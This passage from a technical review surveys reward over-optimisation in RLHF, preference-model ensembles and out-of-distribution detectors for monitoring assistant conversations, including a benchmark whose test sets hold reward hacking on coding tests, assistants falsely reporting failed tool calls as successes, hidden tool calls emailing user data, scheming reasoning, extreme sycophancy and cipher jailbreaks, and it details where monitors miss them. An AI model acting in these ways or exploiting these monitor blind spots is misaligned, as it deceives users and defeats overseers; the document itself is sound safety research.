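They first tried best-of-*n* sampling, in which the assistant writes *n* responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Even with 12,500 responses per prompt, they saw no over-optimisation when they used the minimum or the variance penalty. The plain mean did over-optimise with the noisy labels. The final gold score was up to 75% higher than with a single proxy, but this percentage is hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero.

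Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance. Ensembles of four or five models did about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

The experiment also supports the idea that training moves the assistant toward responses unlike those the proxies were trained on. With noisy labels and the plain mean, the variance between the five proxies grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training, but by only 20% with the variance penalty.

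Disagreement was a poor guide to error for Gleave and Irving but a useful penalty for Coste and colleagues. One likely reason is that Gleave and Irving tested ordinary summaries, while Coste and colleagues tested responses selected for very high scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured both cases in one set-up. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement carried almost no information about quality. On responses from a model trained to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70.

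The second figure is probably too favorable, because that model searched for responses that one preference model scored highly and another scored low, and the low score was often right. Still, the pattern resembles that of the BBC summaries in the previous section, where distance was a poor indicator of quality until the articles became unfamiliar. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise.

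### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times, producing 25 preference models per size.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models on a dialogue task, average accuracy was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both the dialogue task and a summarisation task. A developer who checked only held-out accuracy would not see this disagreement. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including in giving high scores to responses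 that the other models scored lower. Disagreement grew further during reinforcement learning.

The more diverse ensembles worked better. Eisenstein and colleagues tested best-of-*n* sampling on the summarisation task, using a larger preference model to compare each chosen summary with one from the original assistant. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single preference model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. They caution that the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and might share their mistakes. When they used a separate language model as the judge instead, they found more over-optimisation.

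Even the diverse ensembles left some problems untouched. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five:

- On the dialogue task, about half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
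- The accurate summaries also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

All the models in each ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalise. In the kettle example, a padded list that all five models scored at about 2 would beat both other responses under every rule.

It helps to write model *i*'s score as

*r*ᵢ = *r\** + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *r\** is the true value, *b* is an error that all the models share, and *e*ᵢ is the model's own error. Averaging over more models shrinks the individual errors but leaves *b* exactly as it was. The spread doesn't depend on *b* at all, so a shared error of any size is invisible to the detector. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this result for the assistant itself. With unbiased preference models, a larger ensemble brings the assistant closer to the one that the true reward would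 produce. With a shared bias, the assistant still converges, but to whatever the biased average favours.

Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-*n* sampling, which seems to conflict with Eisenstein and colleagues' result. The difference may come from the labels. Coste and colleagues used labels with random noise, and averaging is good at removing random errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons, which can be consistently biased in one direction, so their result is the better guide for a developer who uses human raters.

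#### Cheaper ensembles

Several preference models take several times as much storage and compute as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a single model with three output layers, each giving its own score. In the gold set-up, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this model did about as well as three separate models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the same method to get ten scores from one 2-billion-parameter model. Ten separate copies would take up about 90 GB.

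The saving probably makes these scores less useful, because they share everything except the last layer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that sharing pretraining alone made an ensemble noticeably worse. The gold set-up may not reveal the problem, for the same reason as before.

### Training on the responses that score too high

Disagreement can also help repair a preference model. Bukharin and colleagues used an automated search to find responses that their preference model scored highly but a second model rated poorly. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as the better one, and retrained the preference model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses.

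This is a form of outlier exposure in which the outliers are found automatically. With the repaired preference model, the assistant kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one. Its best performance in the gold set-up rose only slightly, so the main benefit was more robust training. The preference model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, a change that a developer relying on that benchmark would hardly have noticed.

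The method labels its new pairs without human judges. It assumes that a response is bad if it is unfamiliar and a second model gives it a low score, which comes close to treating unfamiliar as unsafe. Bukharin and colleagues checked this assumption on three large public preference models by showing pairs to human judges, who agreed that the high-scoring response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. That agreement is high enough for the method to be useful, but it suggests that some of the automatic labels are wrong. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the assistant worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

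Two rounds also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. And because the search looks for disagreement between two preference models, it can't find errors that both share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this and call for better OOD detection. The lists and padding that Eisenstein and colleagues observed could survive this kind of training.

### Outliers inside the preference model

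A distance measure can flag unusual responses even when preference models agree on them. If half of an assistant's answers turn into lists, they may move away from the familiar responses even though every preference model scores them highly. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended looking for methods of this kind.

The difficulty is that a preference model's activations record a great deal that has nothing to do with quality, such as subject and phrasing. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, therefore force the preference model to compress each response before scoring it. The model turns the response into a bell-shaped cloud of possible codes and draws one code at random, and the final score depends only on that code. Training maximises

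log P(person's choice) − β × KL(cloud ‖ standard bell curve)

for each pair, with the second term added up over both responses. The more detail a code carries about its response, the further its cloud has to be from the standard curve and the higher the cost. Only detail that helps predict people's choices is worth paying for. This approach is called an information bottleneck.

Miao and colleagues then compared the codes of responses from before and after reinforcement learning. They grouped the new responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest old response, and added up these distances, weighted by cluster size, to get an index. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant against an ordinary preference model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer could use such a jump as a signal to stop. InfoRM can monitor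 training even when a different preference model provides the reward, although Miao and colleagues say the index responds with some delay.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a 2025 follow-up by largely the same team, replaces the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance. If the familiar codes follow a bell curve in *d* dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. The method flags a response if fewer than 1% of familiar responses would lie as far out. In two dimensions the cut-off is a squared distance of 9.2, so it would flag the point (1, −1) from the earlier example, at 20, but not (2, 2), at 4.2. The paper uses the share of flagged responses to measure how far training has gone wrong.

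With four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with ordinary preference models. The distance can also act as a penalty on the reward. GPT-4 judged the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Assistant trained with InfoRM and distance penalty, compared with | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfoRM alone | Helpfulness | 28.2% | 47.6% | 24.2% |
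| InfoRM alone | Harmlessness | 39.2% | 44.5% | 16.3% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | Helpfulness | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | Harmlessness | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some over-optimisation. On helpfulness, the distance penalty easily beat the KL penalty, which is consistent with the criticism that a KL penalty also blocks good changes.

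GPT-4 also labelled the over-optimised responses using a list of known symptoms (excessive caution, missing the point, and padding or repetition), so the detector may do worse on symptoms that aren't on the list. The team also removed unusual responses from the reference set to make it fit a bell curve, so the 1% false alarm rate may not hold for ordinary responses in general. Finally, the method depends on the compressed codes, because outliers in an ordinary preference model were not a reliable sign of over-optimisation.

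The detector compares new responses with those the assistant gave before reinforcement learning. The mathematical argument for the distance penalty assumes that the labelled comparisons also came from that earlier assistant. In the main experiments they came from Anthropic instead, and the assistant had first been trained on shared ChatGPT conversations. A "familiar" response is therefore one typical of the earlier assistant, which isn't quite the same as one similar to the preference model's training data. If the assistant improved by changing its style, its responses might look like outliers too.

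### What a deployed assistant gets from this

The preference model is usually not used in conversations after training, so most of the benefit reaches users indirectly, through an assistant that learned fewer bad behaviors.

Best-of-*n* sampling is an exception, since it uses the preference model to choose among responses while the user waits. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a penalty for unfamiliar responses to this step. It trains a small predictor on the assistant's typical responses and uses the prediction error as the OOD score, because the error is low on typical responses and higher on strange ones. The penalty matters most when there are many candidates (up to 512 in the tests), because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad response with an inflated score. Building the detector requires only prompts, not human labels. Products that already sample several responses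 could add the penalty fairly easily, but it wouldn't change the output of products that generate only one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that applies only during training. It reduces the reward when either the preference model or the human raters were uncertain. This at least distinguishes an unfamiliar response from a familiar one that people disagree about.

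Newer assistants also train on tasks with automatic checks, which they can learn to exploit. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) monitors the assistant's activations for this, token by token. In one coding task, the detector's score stayed low during most of the reasoning and rose when the model decided to pass the tests without computing the answer. A language model reviewed 14 apparent false alarms and classified ten as containing reasoning about such an exploit. A detector like this could run in a live product, but it learns from labelled examples of cheating, so it's closer to a guard model than to an OOD detector. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets, totalling 92,761 rows, into a common test for reward-hacking detectors.

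Ensembles look less promising as a live safeguard. They multiply the computation needed and miss errors that their members share, and Feng and colleagues found that an ensemble of guard models didn't help their monitor. Developers could probably make better use of them by checking each new version before release. They would run it on a fixed set of prompts and measure how many more of its responses are outliers than the previous version's. If the number rose sharply, people could read the outliers first, though the rise wouldn't prove that the update was bad.

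## Testing a detector and counting its false alarms

Developers need to know how often a detector flags ordinary, harmless responses, whether they use it to compare versions of an assistant or to monitor live conversations. Without that rate, a rise in outliers from one version to the next means little. Measuring it requires four sets of conversations: familiar and safe, familiar and harmful, unfamiliar and safe, and unfamiliar and harmful. Ganguly and colleagues mostly used two, familiar safe prompts and harmful prompts from other collections.

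### The test procedure

Feng and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations and kept it for every other test. This matters because a developer can't adjust the threshold for a kind of harm that hasn't appeared yet. Since that 1% is only about 22 conversations, the false-alarm rate on new conversations of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%.

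| Test set | What it measures | What a tester could miss without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, safe | False alarms on ordinary traffic | A detector that gets high recall by flagging nearly everything |
| Familiar, harmful | Recall on known kinds of harm | A detector that passes harmful requests in ordinary wording |
| Unfamiliar, harmful | Recall on new kinds of harm | A guard model that recognises only what it trained on |
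| Unfamiliar, safe | False alarms on new, harmless uses | A detector that flags anything strange |

It's best to report results separately for each kind of unfamiliar harm. Feng and colleagues' guard model had an average recall of about 31% across seven kinds, but recall ranged from 0% on insecure code to 82.7% on replies that try to control the user.

The last set is the hardest to collect, because a reference set could lack any number of harmless kinds of input. Feng and colleagues used only Swahili. A developer could add fiction, legal documents, heavy slang and very long chats, along with harmless requests about sensitive subjects. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a study of detecting jailbreaks from the activity of a model's middle layers, reports good separation between harmful prompts and routine chat, but less when the harmless prompts mentioned things like crime or drugs.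 The paper also describes one of these supposedly benign prompts as close to phishing in wording and intent, so a tester should read the examples before trusting their labels.

Detectors that use a reference set should also be tested with different sets, because the result can depend on which examples are included. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a jailbreak detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 safe and 800 harmful reference prompts. On the model Mistral 7B, recall for one type of attack varied from 0% to 100% when they changed only the reference prompts. They also ran the detector with about 50 random seeds per model. The seed in the public release gave the best average AUROC on three of the four models and the second best on the fourth. They don't speculate about the reason, but results from a single seed could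 be too optimistic.

### High AUROC with low recall

A detector on live traffic usually has to run at a false positive rate of 1% or less. AUROC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, so the range that matters to the developer gets only a hundredth of the weight.

Bell curves give a rough idea of what this means. Suppose that safe conversations have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful ones have the same spread but a mean of *d*. Then

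AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

recall = Φ(*d* − *z*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and *z* is the threshold, which is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1%. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a *d* of 1.47, so recall is Φ(−0.86), or 19%.

| AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% | FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 43% | 19% | 5% | 57% |
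| 0.94 | 71% | 45% | 19% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% | 5% |

The first two rows use the AUROC figures that Bai and colleagues got with no harmful examples and with ten. The recall figures are only illustrative. The last column shows that FPR@95 is also a poor guide to how a detector performs at low false positive rates, because it describes the detector at a much lower threshold than most developers could use.

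Real detectors can do much worse than the bell curves predict. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that rely on a model's internal signals, using four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, one of the detectors, MTK, had an average AUROC of 0.962. With bell-curve scores, that AUROC would mean a recall of about 57% at 1% false positives, but MTK's average recall was 17%. None of the four detectors had an average recall above 42% on any model.

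Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of safe prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts catches none of the attacks. Something close to this happened with SAA, an attack that wraps a request in a template and adds an adversarial suffix. On Llama 2 7B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA. It caught 11% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and would have caught all of them at 7.6%.

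A low AUROC can also be misleading. On the same model, a windowed perplexity filter had an average AUROC of 0.574, compared with MTK's 0.935. Yet with thresholds meant to allow 1% false positives, the filter caught 17% of attacks on average, including every SAA prompt, while MTK caught 12.5% and no SAA prompts.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites an earlier example of this problem from work on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Some attacks scored well on average accuracy but couldn't identify a single training record at a realistic threshold.

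Recall at a stated false positive rate is therefore the most useful number, though it can be noisy when few safe prompts determine the rate. With 500 safe prompts, a rate of 1% depends on just five. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) deals with this by averaging recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range below 1% as much weight as the range above it. A developer should also try several thresholds, since the comparison between detectors can change with the threshold. When Feng and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to their guard model, average recall rose by 1 percentage point at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but by 12 points at 2%.

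### How many flags are correct

Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and the detector has 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 45 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 10,044 flags are correct, or about one in 223. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, reading them all takes about 335 hours.

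Doubling recall to 90% would add only 45 flags, which would hardly change the workload. The number of flags depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, and the share that are correct depends heavily on how common harm is. The last column below includes a second, slower check that confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

| Harmful conversations per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share correct | Share correct after second check |
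| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 9,990 | 4.3% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 9,900 | 31% | 89% |
| 500,000 | 225,000 | 5,000 | 98% | 99.9% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate, which is 45 here. When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the multiplier would have to be about 10,000 for half of the flags to be correct. A detector with 45% recall could then raise only about 45 false alarms per million conversations.

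The mix in the last row is close to that of many benchmarks. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested a phishing classifier on a collection in which 51% of the emails were phishing or spam, and 99.2% of its flags were correct. With the same classifier and threshold, the figure fell to 70.7% in a simulated inbox with 2% malicious email. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools that predict violent crime. With an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of "high-risk" labels are correct if half of the people go on to offend, but only 10% if 3% do.

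In the first row of the table, the second check cuts the number of conversations the reviewer has to read from 10,044 to about 540, or 18 hours of reading. This estimate may be optimistic, because the detector's false alarms are the strangest of the harmless conversations, and a check that wrongly confirms 5% of ordinary ones could easily confirm more of these. The second check also can't recover the 55 harmful conversations that the detector missed.

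Unfamiliar but harmless traffic can greatly increase the number of false alarms. Suppose 2% of the harmless conversations are in Swahili and the detector flags 98.4% of those, as one of Feng and colleagues' monitors did. False alarms then rise from about 10,000 to about 29,500.

Developers rarely know how common harm is, and they can't find out from a small random sample. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

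### Detecting the dataset instead of the harm

A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. If the harmless examples are short instructions and the harmful ones are long role-plays, it may only be measuring length. The T3 results raised this worry, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect for classifiers that look for attacks in a model's activations.

Fomin combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time and tested only on that one, AUROC fell to 0.912. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to tell whether a prompt was an attack. Fomin's classifiers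 learned from labelled attacks. An OOD detector is probably even more likely to mistake a difference between datasets for a sign of an attack, because it reacts to any difference from its reference set.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways the sets can differ. In a semantic shift, the meaning changes in a way that matters for the task, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. In a background shift, the style or subject changes but the task doesn't, as when a system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative receives book reviews.

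Different detectors suit different shifts. Arora and colleagues used short film reviews as the familiar data and long ones as the unfamiliar data, and found an AUROC of 0.98 for perplexity and 0.66 for a method based on a classifier's confidence. On news stories from unfamiliar categories, a semantic shift, the AUROC for perplexity dropped to 0.60 and that for the confidence method rose to 0.79.

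Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found a similar trade-off for Mahalanobis distance:

| Source of activations | Average AUROC, background shifts | Average AUROC, semantic shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Same model, fine-tuned on the familiar task | 0.72 | 0.89 |

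One of Chen and colleagues' background tests used short and long film reviews, which averaged 19 and 230 tokens, so length alone could nearly separate them. During fine-tuning, the model's activations carried less and less information about sentence length, and the detector became worse at spotting the long reviews. A developer who tested only on background shifts would choose the pretrained model and might not notice its weakness on changes of meaning. Chen and colleagues propose putting the distances from the pretrained and fine-tuned models on a common scale and averaging them.

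For an assistant, the background includes language, length and formatting, while the meaning that matters is what the user wants or what the response does. A bread recipe in Swahili differs from everyday English chats in background. A plain request for help reading a partner's messages differs mainly in meaning. A safety test should therefore vary the two independently, and several controls can help:

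- **Hold out whole datasets.** Fomin's method works for any detector that learns from several collections. It can show that a high score depends on familiar sources, although the held-out dataset may still have a distinctive format.
- **Try a crude baseline.** Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, with access to the unfamiliar examples. It was almost perfect on their film-review tests but reached only 0.72 on the news categories. Harmful requests contain telling words, so a safety tester would do better to use only length, punctuation and formatting. If that baseline rivals the detector, the test is too easy.
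- **Match the harmless examples to the harmful ones.** For each attack, *SafeDream* (2026) has GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. Three classifiers then check that every turn is harmless. This controls for topic and length, but a different system wrote the attacks, so a detector could still learn to recognise GPT-4o's prose.
- **Change the style of both.** A tester can write the burglary request and the bread recipe in plain English and in a cipher. A detector that flags both ciphered texts and neither plain one is responding to the cipher.

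Feng and colleagues checked that their test conversations overlapped with the training data in length and reading level. They also used a language model to search samples of the training data for each test set's defining feature, such as extreme flattery. The model flagged most of these features in fewer than 4% of training conversations. The highest figure was 7.8%, for controlling replies. Feng and colleagues attributed most of the matches to the model's errors.

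The reference set needs checking too. Tehabsim and colleagues found a few badly formatted entries among MTK's harmful reference prompts. On Llama 2 7B, MTK ranked SAA attacks better when the reference set contained more of these entries (rank correlation 0.83), so part of its apparent performance came from formatting errors.

### When the test is out of date

A test of unfamiliar harm works only if the harm is unfamiliar to the model. Feng and colleagues point out that commercial and open guard models have already trained on huge collections of known failures, so testing one of them on a well-known set of jailbreaks mostly measures recall on familiar harm. If researchers publish a set of new failures, developers are likely to train the next generation of models on them.

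Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on data that left out the failures they wanted to test. These monitors were trained on much less safety data than a production system would be, so their recall figures may not apply to one. The method is better for comparing detectors than for predicting how well a particular product will do.

An outside auditor usually can't retrain the product or inspect its training data. The auditor could instead collect failures that appeared after the model's training ended, though these may resemble older failures. Tests with harmless conversations also go out of date. Once a developer adds Swahili to the reference set, for example, the tester needs another language to measure false alarms on unfamiliar languages.

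### Thresholds on real traffic

A threshold can be wrong from the start if the developer sets it on tidy examples. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. On prompts from real users, MTK's rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. The other detectors, including the perplexity filter, mostly exceeded 5% too. More prompts from Dolly wouldn't have solved the problem, because equally small samples of real prompts gave better thresholds.

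Setting the threshold on real prompts lowered MTK's false positive rate to between 3% and 5%, but it also lowered recall. On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on average with the Dolly threshold and 57% with the new one. Much of the higher recall had depended on a threshold that also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless users.

Real traffic also changes, such as when a school term starts, a product launches in another country, or a new app begins sending the assistant long documents. The old threshold then no longer gives the intended false alarm rate. If the detector scores responses, changes to the assistant can have the same effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studies how changing the settings used to run a model can undermine calibration even when its tasks stay the same.

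### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way to set the threshold with a mathematical limit on false alarms. The developer scores *n* safe conversations that played no part in training and compares each new conversation *x* with them:

*p(x)* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *S(x)*) / (*n* + 1)

The detector flags *x* if *p(x)* is at most the target rate, such as 0.01. With 999 calibration conversations, that happens when no more than nine of them score at least as high as *x*. If the new conversation is safe and nothing sets it apart from the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and causing a false alarm. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of scores, except that ties can make false alarms rarer. A target of 0.01 requires at least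 99 calibration conversations, because with fewer, *p(x)* can't be that low.

The proof assumes exchangeability. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI systems, defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same when the examples change order. In practice, new safe conversations must come from the same mix as the old ones. When they don't, the limit Bista and colleagues give for the false positive rate is the target plus the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new safe conversations. For example, if 5% of harmless traffic moves to a use that the calibration set lacks, the limit rises from 1% to 6%. In one of their tests, they calibrated on one collection of legitimate emails and got a false positive rate of 2.1% on another, against a target of 1%.

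The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that a developer has only one such set, and its false positive rate may be above the average. With 999 conversations and continuous scores, nearly half of all calibration sets would give an actual false positive rate above 1%, and about one in 40 would give a rate above 1.7%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter method whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but this method can detect fewer outliers.

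The guarantee also doesn't cover recall. *Conf-Guard* (2026) notes that a conformal method can meet its guarantee trivially and still be useless. A detector that never flags anything, for example, has no false alarms. When Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate emails for phishing, it used only ten different scores, which left few possible thresholds. Conformal calibration reduced the false positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. They concluded that this version wasn't fit to deploy.

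The false-alarm limit applies to safe traffic as a whole, so it doesn't protect small groups of users. If 1% of safe conversations are in Swahili, a detector could flag all of them and no other safe conversations, and still meet a 1% limit.

Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 calibration examples, and a fresh set after every change to the detector. If a developer builds that set only from conversations that the old detector cleared, it will lack the highest-scoring safe ones. The new threshold will then be too low and produce more false alarms than planned.

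A developer can also use the same *p* values to notice drift without labelling anything. As long as safe traffic matches the calibration set and harm is rare, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 0 is evidence that the traffic has changed, but the cause could be a wave of attacks or many new users asking for recipes in Swahili.

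## Pairing the detector with a safety classifier

A developer can run an OOD detector alongside a guard model to try to catch more harm. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested this pairing on their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Adding two detectors raised a guard model's average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% at the same false positive rate on familiar conversations. It also made the combined monitor flag nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

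### Keeping the test failures out of training

Feng and colleagues started from pretrained models and trained every monitor on only two datasets, so that the test failures would be unfamiliar. The first contains 533,620 ordinary instruction-following examples, and the second contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. For the second, the team took prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference data, and told a language model to answer them with a chosen degree of harmful intent. A judge model then scored each answer for harmfulness, and the score determined the label.

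The team kept seven kinds of failure out of this data and used them as tests:

| Test set | Conversations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | A user asks in a simple letter-swapping cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant answers |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | A function call to create a playlist fails, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready |
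| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | A user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's stored data to somebody without mentioning it |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes a web page for deleting repair records that lets an attacker tamper with the database |
| Scheming | 1,006 | In its visible reasoning, the assistant plans to put an angry driver in danger, then suggests a walk along the hard shoulder |
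| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant praises a user who claims to have murdered 13 people |
| Controlling replies | 1,499 | The assistant coaches a user with no receipt to lie and make a scene in a shop |

The scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets use prompts from the same source as the training data. Some of their replies may also resemble the training data, which already includes answers written with harmful intent. The controlling replies are the clearest case because they had the highest match rate in the team's search of the training data, and the guard model caught most of them on its own.

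The same search found the defining feature in 92.8% to 100% of the test conversations it sampled, depending on the set. A few test conversations look harmless. One from the sycophancy set is a plain answer about a parmesan puff recipe, and a good monitor should pass it.

### Adding the scores together

The combined monitor uses a weighted sum:

*S_combined(x)* = *S_guard(x)* + λ × *S_OOD(x)*

The weight λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw scores are much smaller. To use perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together, the team first puts them on a common scale and averages them.

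A larger λ gives the detector more influence. Feng and colleagues pick the largest λ that doesn't reduce the monitor's recall on familiar harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They use familiar harm because, by assumption, a developer has no unfamiliar harm to test on.

The invented scores below show how the sum behaves with a λ of 0.1 and a threshold of 8.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged? |
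| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a cover letter | −4 | 60 | 2 | No |
| Plain request of a known harmful kind | 5 | 65 | 11.5 | Yes |
| Burglary advice in a cipher | 0 | 90 | 9 | Yes |
| Failed function call reported as a success | −5 | 95 | 4.5 | No |
| Bread recipe in Swahili | −4 | 130 | 9 | Yes |

The cipher request gets a neutral score from the guard model, so its distance from the familiar data is enough to push it over the threshold. The function call is even further away, but it still passes because its guard score is so low. Feng and colleagues describe flagging a conversation that fails *either* check. A sum doesn't quite do this, since a very low guard score can cancel a high OOD score. Separate thresholds would avoid the problem, but the two checks would then have to share the 1% false-alarm allowance.

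The rule for choosing λ also looks fragile. The familiar harmful set has only 784 conversations, so a single extra miss can rule out a larger weight. Because the team chose λ on the same conversations they report results for, the combined monitor's recall on familiar harm couldn't have been lower than the guard model's.

### What the detectors added

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last row averages only the seven unfamiliar sets.

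| Test set | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
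| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average, all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average, unfamiliar only | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include familiar harm. Excluding it, the two detectors raise average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. This 7.9-point gain is slightly larger than the gain in the published averages, and it starts from a lower recall. Jailbreaks account for over two-fifths of it, and the average gain on the other six sets is about 5 points.

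Insecure code and deception about tool calls still go almost undetected. No pairing of the guard model with these two detectors caught as much as 10% of any of the three sets, and adding perplexity made the monitor worse at finding hidden tool calls. This is a serious gap for assistants that act on a user's behalf, because these are the sets in which the assistant takes actions instead of just talking.

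Feng and colleagues also ran the guard model alone with a looser threshold that flags 2% of familiar safe conversations, and its average recall rose to 44.1%. Adding the two detectors therefore raises recall roughly as much as allowing twice as many false alarms on ordinary traffic. With a stricter threshold of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised average recall by only 1.8 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%.

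### Why tool calls and code get through

The team's explanation for perplexity is that averaging over a long conversation dilutes a strange passage. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but only a few tokens are surprising. In a sycophantic reply, the flattery spans many tokens, so the average goes up. The brackets and field names of a function call are probably also easy to predict, which could make these conversations look more familiar than ordinary chat and explain why recall fell.

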